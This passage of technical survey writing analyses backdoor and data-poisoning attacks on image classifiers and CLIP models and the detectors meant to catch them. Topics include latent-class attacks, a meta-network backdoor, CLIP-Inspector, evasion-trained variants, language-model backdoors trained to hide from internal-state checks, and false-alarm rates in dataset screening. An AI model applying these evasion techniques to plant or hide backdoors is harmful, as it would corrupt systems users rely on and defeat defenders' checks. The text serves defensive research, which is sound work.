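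### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks have no trigger to reconstruct. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, for example, made CLIP misclassify one picture. A defender who suspected that picture would have only one positive example to train the probe on and none left to test it.

Attacks that target a single picture are less dependable than those that use a patch. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10 in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. Witches' Brew, which slightly alters training pictures to change how the network classifies the target, succeeded 45% of the time on one network design and 8% on another. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had access to the network the victim was adapting, and 8.5% when the attacker didn't. A successful attack is also much less useful, because the attacker has to choose the picture before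 training and can't reuse the attack on others.

An attack on a whole category of images is more serious. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) trained classifiers with no label for one kind of object, after giving all the training pictures of that object another label. For instance, a model with nine classes, none of them "frog", might learn from thousands of pictures of frogs labelled "ship". It then classifies new frogs as ships without any patch. An attacker might use this to get an unauthorised person past a face-recognition system.

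The researchers tested all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. On average, the models gave the attacker's answer for 93.4% of new images of the hidden class. Their average accuracy on the nine known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, the attack success rate was 77.2%.

A clean model's ordinary errors can't explain much of the result. Without a "frog" class, such a model must still assign frog images to one of the nine classes it knows, and it would probably label many cats as dogs. But for each hidden class, the shares of its answers across the nine known classes add up to 100%, so averaged over all 90 pairs, it would give the "attacker's" answer exactly one time in nine, or 11.1%.

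A linear probe could be trained to tell frogs from ships, but its success wouldn't be evidence of poisoning, since most good encoders separate the two anyway. If anything, the attack might make them harder to separate, because training no longer favors keeping them apart. The defender also has no reason to test frogs over anything else the model has no label for.

Yang and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't need examples of the hidden class. It generates an image z by minimising

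C(z) + βH(z)

where C(z) measures how closely the model's internal features for z resemble the typical features of the known classes, and H(z) measures the model's uncertainty about its answer. The result is an image that the model confidently labels "ship" although it has little in common with ordinary ships. In a clean model such images should be hard to find. In an attacked model, something like a frog would fit. Some of the generated images did have recognisable features of the hidden class, such as cross shapes when it was "airplane".

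The detector had an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.60 on each for the better of two ordinary backdoor detectors. There were only ten clean models per dataset, so these results provide little information about how often it would raise false alarms. The attack was also about as heavy as possible. On CIFAR-10, the hidden class has as many training pictures as the target class, so half of the images labeled "ship" were frogs, which anyone looking through them would notice. It is unclear whether the attack would still work with a few hundred frogs, or whether the detector would still catch it.

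### A backdoor outside the image encoder

The probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests the wrong part of the model. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's own images. The provider freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains only a small network, called the meta-network. For each image, this network produces a few vectors, which go into the text encoder along with the class names.

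In ordinary zero-shot classification, the caption for "banana" has the same embedding whatever the picture. Here it depends on the picture. If z is the image's embedding, t_c the text encoder's output for class c, and h the meta-network, the score for class c changes from

cos(z, t_c) to cos(z, t_c(h(z)))

A dishonest provider can train the meta-network so that a trigger in the image shifts the text embeddings and makes the model label the image "banana". Jindal and colleagues focus on an attack called BadCLIP, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of the intensity range. It is different from the patch attack of the same name in the section on interventions.

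A successful attack therefore no longer guarantees a linear boundary, because the weights for each class change with the image.

Jindal and colleagues plot the embeddings of clean and triggered images and find that they largely overlap, while the meta-network's outputs for triggered images form tight clusters. A linear probe on the image embeddings could still separate clean from triggered images, because the embeddings have 512 dimensions and the plot has only two.

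If the trigger shifted every embedding by 0.2 in the same direction, and ordinary embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.042 in every direction, the shift would be almost 5 standard deviations and a linear probe would be about 99% accurate. A plot along two random directions would typically show only a sixteenth of the shift, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the two groups would look almost completely mixed. Jindal and colleagues describe the attack as a tiny change in the image embedding that the meta-network amplifies. The embeddings must therefore differ, but the main paper doesn't report a linear probe that would show how easy the difference is to find.

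Even a good probe score would be useless as evidence here. The provider did not modify the image encoder, so the suspect and reference encoders are the same network, and any patch would get the same score on both. The defender would correctly conclude that nobody had poisoned the encoder, but the model as a whole would still be backdoored. The defender could instead train the probe on the meta-network's outputs and use an honestly trained meta-network for comparison.

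CLIP-Inspector tests the model's outputs directly, so it doesn't matter where the backdoor is. For each of up to 50 candidate classes, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model classify 1,000 unrelated photographs as that class. It scores each class by how well the pattern works and how easy it was to find, and flags the model if one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

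The researchers tested 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. The detector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. Calling every model backdoored would have been right for 40, so the AUC of 0.973 is better evidence than the 94% accuracy. The threshold may not suit other models, because the highest of 50 scores from a clean model will often be at least two standard deviations above average, about two times in three if the scores follow a normal distribution. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few known clean and poisoned models where possible.

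They also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to respond to triggers blended into the image. The same method identified these backdoors too, without any changes.

### Poisoned images that blend in

Many detectors that work without trigger labels depend on poisoned images forming their own cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that poisoned images need not cluster apart from the target class's clean images, even when the attacker controls only some of the training data.

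Qi and colleagues' result concerns target-class separability, such as whether patched cats look different from real bananas in the embeddings. A successful attack on a linear classifier still guarantees same-image separability, meaning that images with the patch can be told apart from the same images without it. The result is therefore a serious problem for someone cleaning a dataset, but much less of one for a patch probe.

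When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary using the true labels, the poisoned and clean images in the target class still had different distributions, although these were much closer together than in ordinary attacks. Whether an attacker could remove the difference entirely by poisoning data alone was an open question when they wrote.

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that an attacker who poisons data has to trade undetectability against robustness, the backdoor's ability to survive attempts to repair the model, because adding more poisoned examples makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to notice. With trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, their defences stopped every attack they tested, and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

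The paper's formal definition of detection concerns a whole model. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives a poisoned or a clean model, and the defender has to say which it is. A patch probe measures something else, and an attacker can't hide a conspicuous checkerboard from it by poisoning fewer pictures, because a clean encoder may register the checkerboard anyway. Poisoning fewer pictures might, however, shrink the gap between the suspect encoder and the reference encoder. If the trade-off holds for that gap too, a backdoor too weak to show up in the comparison would also be easier to remove, and a defender with an inconclusive result could repair the encoder as a precaution.

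Other experiments partly support the trade-off. Jindal and colleagues tested a version of BadCLIP designed to evade their detector. Its attack success rate was 64.35%, compared with 98.48% for the original, and the detector still caught it reliably. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored language models to match a clean model's internal states on ordinary prompts. The training cut the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 39% to 9%. But backdoors that make the model write negatively still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one base model that the training ruined. In all these experiments the attacker controlled the training, and Lukas and Kerschbaum expect such attackers to have an easier time than those who can only poison data.

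### When almost every flag is wrong

Even a very accurate probe will mostly flag clean images if poisoned ones are rare. Suppose a dataset has 3 million images, 300 of them poisoned, and a probe catches 99% of the poisoned images but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 297 poisoned images and 29,997 clean ones, so only about 1% of the flagged images are poisoned.

In general, if π is the poisoned share of the data, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

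πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. In the table, the detection rate stays at 99% while f falls. The last column shows how many standard deviations apart the average scores of clean and poisoned pictures would have to be to reach those rates, if both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| False-alarm rate | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right | Separation needed |
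|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,997 | 1.0% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9.0% | 5.4 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 49.8% | 6.0 |

AUC alone is a poor measure of how useful a detector is for screening a dataset. The detector in the first row would have an AUC of 99.95%, which sounds nearly perfect.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in larger datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that it doesn't take more poisoned examples to poison a larger language model. If 300 pictures were also enough to poison a dataset of 300 million, a detector that flags 1% of clean pictures would flag about 3 million of them, and only about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

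How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the 30,294 flagged pictures. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the dataset and leave only three poisoned pictures, probably too few for a patch attack. Checking each flagged picture by hand would take much longer.

The defender couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the dataset was poisoned. A clean dataset of the same size would produce about 30,000 flags, only 294 fewer. The count typically varies by about 170 by chance, and the defender would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point to notice the difference.

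A test of one suspected patch doesn't have this problem, because the defender decides how many of the test images carry the patch. With 500 patched images and 500 unpatched ones, a probe with the same error rates would classify about 990 correctly, while random guessing would get about 500 right, give or take 16. The rarity of poisoned images in the training set doesn't affect this result, and the defender can rely on the total without trusting the classification of any single image.

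The rarity of real triggers becomes a problem again if the defender tests many patches. Suppose they compare the suspect and reference encoders on 1,000 candidate patches, one of which is the real trigger, and chance produces a suspicious gap 1% of the time. About ten harmless patches will then look as suspicious as the trigger. The defender can still check so few patches directly, by counting how many answers each one changes to the same class.
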